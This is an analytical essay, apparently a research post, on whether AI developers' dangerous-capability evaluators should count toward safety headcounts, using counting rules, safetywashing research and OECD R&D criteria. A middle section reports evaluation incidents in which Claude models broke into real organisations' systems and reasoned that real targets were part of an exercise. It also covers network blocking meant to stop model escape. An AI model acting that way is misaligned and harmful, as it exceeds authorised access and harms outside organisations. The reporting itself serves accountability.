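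Anthropic also has an "Evaluation and oversight" group, listed on *Alignment*, the web page of its alignment team. The group tests whether models remain honest and harmless in many different situations, not whether they have dangerous capabilities. A search for staff with "evaluation" in their team's name would find this group but miss the Frontier Red Team.

Much less is public about the other two companies. At OpenAI, red-teaming feeds into the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind runs its own safety evaluations. Goldman reports that the teams at both sit closer to technical security and research than Anthropic's did, but does not say how large they are or whom they report to. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind's governance body formally review the results, but who manages the evaluators is a separate question. Outsiders will also find it harder to tell evaluators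 from other researchers if the two work together, especially where one person does both jobs.

### How much difference evaluators make

The number of evaluators at the four companies in Olson's tally is not public, so the table uses invented numbers to show how much evaluators could affect the shares. Outsiders can't tell whether the 373 already includes evaluators, so correcting for them could raise or lower the count. All the shares assume a total of 11,000 employees.

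| Hypothetical number of evaluators | Share if the 373 includes them and an analyst takes them out | Share if the 373 omits them and an analyst adds them |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (equal to 4% of the 373) | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 75 (equal to 20%) | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| 149 (equal to 40%) | 2.0% | 4.7% |

Anthropic's red team had 15 people in 2025. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a team that size and xAI had none, excluding the resulting 45 evaluators would reduce the share from 3.4% to 3.0%. To reach 149, the three companies would need about 50 evaluators each. That seems high for dangerous capabilities alone, but it might be realistic if the analyst also counted people who test behaviour and safeguards.

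Safety staff are a small minority of employees in every row, so a critic can argue that developers employ few of them without deciding whether evaluators count as safety staff.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because a ranking by safety headcount could depend entirely on whether evaluators are counted, which readers may not be told. For example, if two developers have 1,000 employees each, Company A might have 40 safety staff, including 20 evaluators, and Company B might have 30, including 5 evaluators. With evaluators included, safety staff make up 4% of A's workforce and 3% of B's. Without them, the shares are 2% and 2.5%, so B ranks higher.

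### Staff who move to safety work

A company can also change its safety headcount quickly by moving people. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026. Later in the year, it moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security indefinitely. When Amodei announced the training delay in November, he said more than 100 others were moving to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Rojas reports that both later groups came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), the teams that do most to advance Anthropic's models.

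The product engineers came from a different part of the company, so the groups probably overlap little. Together they include more than 250 people, which is about two-thirds of the 373 that Olson reportedly found at four companies in March and nearly 5% of the roughly 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September. An analyst who counted all of them in December could calculate a higher safety share for Anthropic than the March average, even without counting anyone who had worked on safety all along.

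Whether evaluation teams count as safety staff depends largely on whether security counts as safety work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a configuration error in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic attributed the incidents to both poor operational security and faults in the models' alignment.

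One of Anthropic's later precautions was to block most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. This makes it harder to steal the company's models and harder for a model to escape during a test, so an analyst could reasonably classify an engineer's work on it as either corporate security or AI safety.

Outsiders can learn little about evaluation teams from the November transfers. Rojas does not list dangerous-capability evaluation among the destinations, though some of the people working on safeguards will presumably test those safeguards. Anthropic could therefore report a large increase in safety staff while the team that measures dangerous capabilities stayed the same size.

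Transferring an employee to safety changes the balance of work more than hiring a new one, because it also takes someone away from making models stronger. If a company has 500 people on capabilities and 100 on safety, hiring 100 more for safety lowers the ratio from 5 to 1 to 2.5 to 1, while moving 100 people across lowers it to 2 to 1. The effect lasts as long as those people stay in safety, and Anthropic described only the earlier group's move as indefinite.

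### Work that people no longer do

Headcounts also leave out AI agents, which now do much of the work at these companies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month.

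Fifteen evaluators with many AI agents may run more tests than a much larger team could a year earlier. Agents may also increase the output of the staff building the models. If most of the agents work on making models more capable, the share of effort spent on safety can fall while the headcount stays the same.

The number of people still matters because someone has to check what the agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. This matters especially in evaluation, where the hard part is often deciding what an ambiguous result means. For example, agents could run Anthropic's automated biology tests overnight, but experts would still have to judge whether the model could replace a leading specialist.

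Developers could make their figures much more useful by publishing how many people and how much computing power they devote to each kind of safety work, listing dangerous-capability evaluation separately. Readers could then compare companies on the same basis, with or without evaluators.

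## Does reuse mean evaluation staff should not count as safety staff?

If a developer listed its evaluators separately, readers could include them in its safety headcount or leave them out, but they would still need a reason for choosing. The main reason to leave them out is that the company also uses their results to sell its models and improve them. A critic could put the argument in three steps:

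1. The company would test for these abilities anyway, because its product and research staff want to know what its models can do.
2. The results help the company sell its models and build better ones.
3. The money it spends on evaluators therefore shows no extra spending on safety.

This is a fairly good argument about some evaluators and a poor one about others, depending on what they test.

### Would the company do this work anyway?

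Anthropic sells a product that scans customers' code for vulnerabilities, so it would need people to measure how well its models find them even if nobody there worried about attacks. A company that hopes to automate AI research would also want to measure how well its models do that research. But few customers want help with pathogens, so a company that cared only about sales would be unlikely to pay biologists to rate a model's advice on biological weapons.

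Even in cybersecurity, a sales team would want different tests. Someone choosing a code scanner needs to know how well the public version works, not how much the model would help an attacker with its safeguards off.

There is also some evidence that companies were not paying for enough of these tests themselves. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a call for proposals from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, offers money for benchmarks of abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe. A charity would have little reason to pay for such tests if the market already supplied them. Developers or outside testers have used several benchmarks from the funder's earlier round, which opened in November 2023, to test frontier models before release, but a developer's use of a test someone else paid for does not show that it would have paid for the test itself.

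A company might also have to do the work anyway, because California's SB 53 requires assessments of catastrophic risk. To measure voluntary effort, an analyst would have to subtract the staff a company needs to comply with the law, as well as those it needs for sales.

### Does a commercial benefit cancel the cost?

Cybersecurity test results clearly help to sell models, much more than biological weapons results do. But even when results help sales, the company may still be spending extra on safety.

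Suppose an evaluation team costs $10 million a year and its results bring in $6 million of additional profit. The team still costs the company a net $4 million. If the results bring in $12 million instead, the team pays for itself, and employing it is not evidence that the company is sacrificing profit. In both cases, the evaluators run the same tests and the people deciding on a release have the same information. The commercial benefit reduces the team's net cost without making its work less useful for safety.

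The calculation should also include what the company does because of the results. If it responds to a high score by adding a filter that loses it $20 million in profit, the team that brought in $12 million has left the company $18 million worse off (10 + 20 − 12). Evaluators can therefore cost a company far more than their salaries. Anthropic's filters have interfered with ordinary programming. The company also kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale, though it may have lost little by doing so if it was short of chips. A company that wanted only the publicity could run the same tests without promising to act on them.

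Defenders of counting evaluators can also reply that gating depends on them, because nobody can decide which safeguards a model needs without measuring what it can do. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) takes this view. It lists research priorities drawn up around a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and is limited to work that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". The list includes the assessment of dangerous capabilities because important decisions about development and release depend on it. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the contributors, so developers' employees had a say in what the field calls safety research.

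Evaluators have a better claim to be counted as safety staff than others whose work is necessary for testing, because their job is to find out whether a model is dangerous. Testing also requires electricians to keep the data centre running, but nobody counts them as safety staff. An engineer who runs the same hacking test as an evaluator, but only to compare two versions of a product, has a weaker claim, even if the release team later reads the scores.

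A third reply is that evaluators do not control how other people use their results. This is a good defense of the evaluators personally. It matters less for a headcount, because people use headcounts to judge the company, which does control how it uses the results. Publicity can also be part of an evaluator's job, as it was for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team.

### Work done and willingness to pay

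People use a safety headcount to measure both how much safety work a company does and how much it is willing to give up for safety. Critics and job applicants usually want to know the second.

When a company uses test results in marketing, its safety headcount becomes less reliable, mainly as a measure of what it would sacrifice for safety. An evaluator whose results attract customers may do excellent safety work at no net cost to the company, so employing that person is weak evidence of willingness to sacrifice. Employing a specialist in biological weapons is better evidence, because the company gets less in return.

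Research use could damage both measures. If researchers study the tasks a model failed and train its successor to do them, the evaluation has helped to create the danger it was meant to detect. How much this matters depends on whether they could have found the same weaknesses another way. Developers have many internal benchmarks, so one more may make little difference to them, but governments and the public could learn something from it that they had no other way of learning. There is no public case of a developer using a dangerous-capability result in this way. On present evidence, then, reuse weakens the headcount much more as a sign of willingness than as a measure of work done.

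The same problem affects other safety staff. A researcher who gets a model to follow instructions more reliably has made it safer in some respects and also easier to sell. If a commercial benefit disqualified evaluators from counting as safety staff, it would disqualify that researcher too, and any successful company might be left with only the few safety staff whose work has no commercial value.

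### When safety measures track general ability

Companies can also present ordinary progress as progress on safety, a practice known as safetywashing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which safety benchmarks make this easy. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, using the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then compared the models' ranking on it with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other.

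Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a conversation test used to measure alignment with human preferences. A developer could raise its score on such a test by training a larger model, then advertise the result as a safety improvement.

The tests of weapons knowledge gave the opposite result. Ren and colleagues used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and reversed its scoring, so that models scored higher for knowing less. These scores had correlations with general ability of −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. More capable models knew more that could help an attacker, so a company could not make itself look safer on these tests by building a bigger model. They concluded that such tests are not prone to safetywashing.

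This finding helps defend evaluators against the charge that they present capability as safety, but it also somewhat supports the claim that the company would have learned the same thing anyway. The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another. The weapons tests correlated more strongly than that with general ability, so someone who knew a model's ordinary scores could have guessed roughly where it would rank on the weapons tests.

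A rank is not enough for a release decision, however, because the developer needs to know how much the model would help an attacker. A multiple-choice test of background knowledge cannot measure that. The models in the study also ranged from very small to fairly large, and rankings are easier to predict when models differ so much in size. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, found no increase in biological risk to match the gains in scientific ability that OpenAI reported.

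Ren and colleagues also describe "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. A headcount based on team names has the same weakness, because it would count a safety team member who spent the year improving a coding benchmark.

Their method has no simple equivalent for staff, because it correlates benchmark scores with general ability and employees have no such scores. The closest thing would be a breakdown of how employees spend their time, which only the company could provide.

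### When the evaluations cause harm

Evaluators can also create danger by running their tests. In its first account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". To measure the most the models could do, the company had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and left off its usual filters.

The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic reached two of the three before it published, and neither had noticed the break-ins. In August the AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet.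 According to Anthropic, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Six of the 141,006 runs led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43. This estimate is very rough, since four of the six runs used the same scenario and Anthropic has since tightened its precautions. Even so, it shows that more testing does not automatically mean more safety, because the benefit depends on what people learn from the tests and whether they can contain the models.

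After the incidents, both companies slowed some of their work and strengthened their test environments. Anthropic also learned that its models could reason their way into treating a real target as part of an exercise. Only the newest of its three models stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three uncontrolled incidents could not establish that. If the pattern is real, some of the improvement may have come from general ability instead of safety work, an ambiguity that Ren and colleagues found in many benchmarks.

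A harmful accident is a poor reason to remove evaluators from the safety headcount, because the headcount records what people are employed to do. A hospital still counts a surgeon among its medical staff after an operation goes wrong. After such an accident, though, there is good reason not to treat the headcount as a measure of how safe the company is.

The incidents also make it harder to say who belongs on an evaluation team. Anthropic now asks outside cybersecurity testers to check that the test environment is sealed before every evaluation, tell the model explicitly what is off limits, and monitor each run as it happens. Headcount rises by five whether a company hires five people for this work, which makes its evaluations safer without measuring anything new, or five more testers and no one to contain the models, which may make the evaluations more dangerous.

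### The comparison with drug trials

Pharmaceutical companies must test new drugs on volunteers before selling them, and they have long cited the same results to persuade doctors to prescribe them. Few people would deny that the trial staff contribute to safety. This supports the reply that a commercial benefit does not cancel a safety benefit.

The comparison with drug trials is weaker when staff numbers are used as evidence of a company's willingness to pay. Drug companies run trials because regulators will not let them sell the drug otherwise. The number of people running compulsory trials is therefore poor evidence of how much a company cares about patients, and its voluntary tests might be better evidence. Most dangerous-capability testing is still closer to voluntary, so the number of evaluators is better evidence of an AI developer's priorities than the number of trial staff is of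 a drug company's. This difference will shrink as more states and countries make testing compulsory.

The comparison with drug trials fails in two other ways. An outside regulator judges a drug trial, while an AI developer usually judges its own test results. A drug trial also measures benefits and side effects separately, so a company can advertise that its drug lowers blood pressure while warning that it causes headaches. In a hacking test, the same score can measure both the benefit and the danger, so a developer that advertises the benefit may also be advertising the danger.

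### What the Frascati Manual would count

Government statisticians face a similar problem when they decide which of a company's activities count as research and development (R&D). Their standard guide, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, requires the work to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and recorded so that others can transfer or reproduce the results.

By these criteria, only some testing is research. The table applies four of the manual's rules to evaluation work, though the manual does not discuss dangerous-capability tests.

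| Rule in the manual | Similar evaluation work | Would it count as R&D? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude routine tests, even if research staff carry them out | Running an existing virology test on each new model | No |
| Include the development of new or much better testing methods | Designing a replacement for a saturated test | Yes |
| Include a special programme of blood tests for patients on a new drug, but not routine blood tests | An uplift trial that compares people with and without a model | Probably |
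| Generally exclude demonstrations that show investors and customers what a technology could do | Repeating a hacking test to get a figure for a launch post | No, unless it has a clear role in a research project |

The OECD manual also counts a pilot plant, a small factory for trying out a new process, as R&D if its main purpose is not commercial. This holds even if the company sells what the plant produces, and the OECD does not deduct the sales from the plant's cost. The plant stops counting once the experiments end and it becomes an ordinary factory. By analogy, an evaluation team would still count as safety staff if the marketing department quoted its results, but not if producing figures for marketing became its main job.

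The manual uses a stricter rule for expensive projects with two purposes. For example, the first of a new line of icebreakers may serve as an experiment and also break ice, and the OECD attributes to R&D only the additional cost of making the ship experimental. Under the same rule, a company would count only the evaluators it employs beyond those it would need for its products. The critic's argument supports a rule close to this one, which would usually still count some evaluators.

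The biggest problem with the comparison is that the manual defines R&D by whether work produces new knowledge, not whether it improves safety. A routine check that a filter is switched on would not count as R&D, yet it could have caught Anthropic's eleven-month failure to filter its contractors' conversations. Inventing a better way to train a hacking model would count, even though it might make the world less safe. Statisticians have good reasons to exclude routine tests from R&D, but a count of safety staff should include the people who run them.

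The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft addition to the manual, summarises guidance from the British tax authority. A company can claim testing as R&D if the purpose is to feed the results back into development, but not if it only wants to confirm that finished software works. Under this rule, evaluators who helped to improve a model would have a stronger claim than evaluators who only checked whether it was dangerous. The critic, by contrast, treats any help in improving the model as a reason not to count evaluators as safety staff.

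### Four ways to count

An invented company shows how much the choice of rule matters. It has 5,000 employees, of whom 200 work on safety, including 30 evaluators. If it had no interest in safety, it would still employ 12 of the evaluators for product and research reasons, so the other 18 are additional. The table also includes a smaller company with 1,000 employees and 25 safety staff, 20 of whom are evaluators. The same 60% of its evaluators, or 12 people, are additional.

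| Rule | Safety share, company of 5,000 | Safety share, company of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Count every evaluator | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Count only additional evaluators | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Count each evaluator as one-third | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Count no evaluators | 3.4% | 0.5% |

Counting every evaluator is the best rule for someone who wants to know how many people do safety work. It is also the easiest to check, because it requires only a list of jobs. But it overstates the company's sacrifice, since the company would employ 12 of the 30 evaluators anyway.

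Counting no evaluation staff as safety staff is also simple, but it treats the 18 additional evaluators as if the company had hired them to sell models. The result is still useful as a minimum count of safety staff for a reader who distrusts the company's job descriptions.

The one-third rule divides each evaluator equally among release, scaling and marketing. But a marketing department can quote a test score without making it less useful for the release decision. Under the rule, an evaluator's safety share also depends on how many uses the company finds for the scores. If the company began using the same scores to train its sales staff, each evaluator would fall from a third of a safety employee to a quarter while doing the same work. It is also not obvious that only the release decision counts as safety, because a company may also use a result to delay training a stronger model.

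It makes more sense to count evaluation staff by the share of their time they spend on safety. The OECD distinguishes between the headcount of research staff and their full-time equivalent, which counts someone who spends half the week on research as half a person. An evaluator who spent two days a week testing for weapons risks and three days comparing products would count as 0.4 of a safety employee. The distinction also matters for temporary transfers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring of 2026. It intended them to return, and most teams had met its conditions for returning by early summer. If all 150 had stayed for three months, a headcount in May would have included all of them, but they would have added only about 38 full-time equivalents over the year.

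Counting only the additional evaluators is the best rule for measuring willingness to pay, but it is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe how many evaluators a company would employ if it did not care about safety. The company could estimate that number, but it would have an incentive to call most of its evaluators additional. Outsiders could look for work with little commercial value, such as tests of biological-weapons capabilities or tests of model versions that customers cannot buy. They could also compare the company with a rival that sells similar products and has no safety framework, though the two might differ in many other ways.

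Some companies may refuse to separate safety work from product work. The OECD notes that Amazon does not report its R&D separately in its financial reports to the SEC. Amazon argued that it researches, develops and maintains its products at the same time, so any separation would be "imprecise". An AI developer could make the same argument about evaluators who split their time between testing for danger and helping a product team.

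To be consistent, an analyst would have to apply the additional-staff rule to the other 170 safety employees too. Some of them probably make the models more reliable for customers, and the company would employ those people anyway. If that were true of 50 of the 170, only 138 of the 200 safety staff would be additional, or 2.8% of the workforce. Leaving out those 50 would lower the share by one percentage point, more than leaving out every evaluator would.

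The choice of rule changes the larger company's share by at most 0.6 percentage points, but the smaller company's share is five times as high with evaluators as without them. The smaller company may know a good deal about how dangerous its models are and have only five people working to make them safer. Another company with 25 safety staff and no evaluators would have the opposite problem, but both would report the same total of 25.

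The definition would matter more if governments set a minimum. One proposal for slowing AI development would require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to alignment and safety. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz finds the idea appealing but sees obvious problems in defining it. A minimum share of staff would have the same problems. If the law required 2%, the smaller company would already comply if every evaluator counted as safety staff, but would have to move 15 people from other work into safety if none did.
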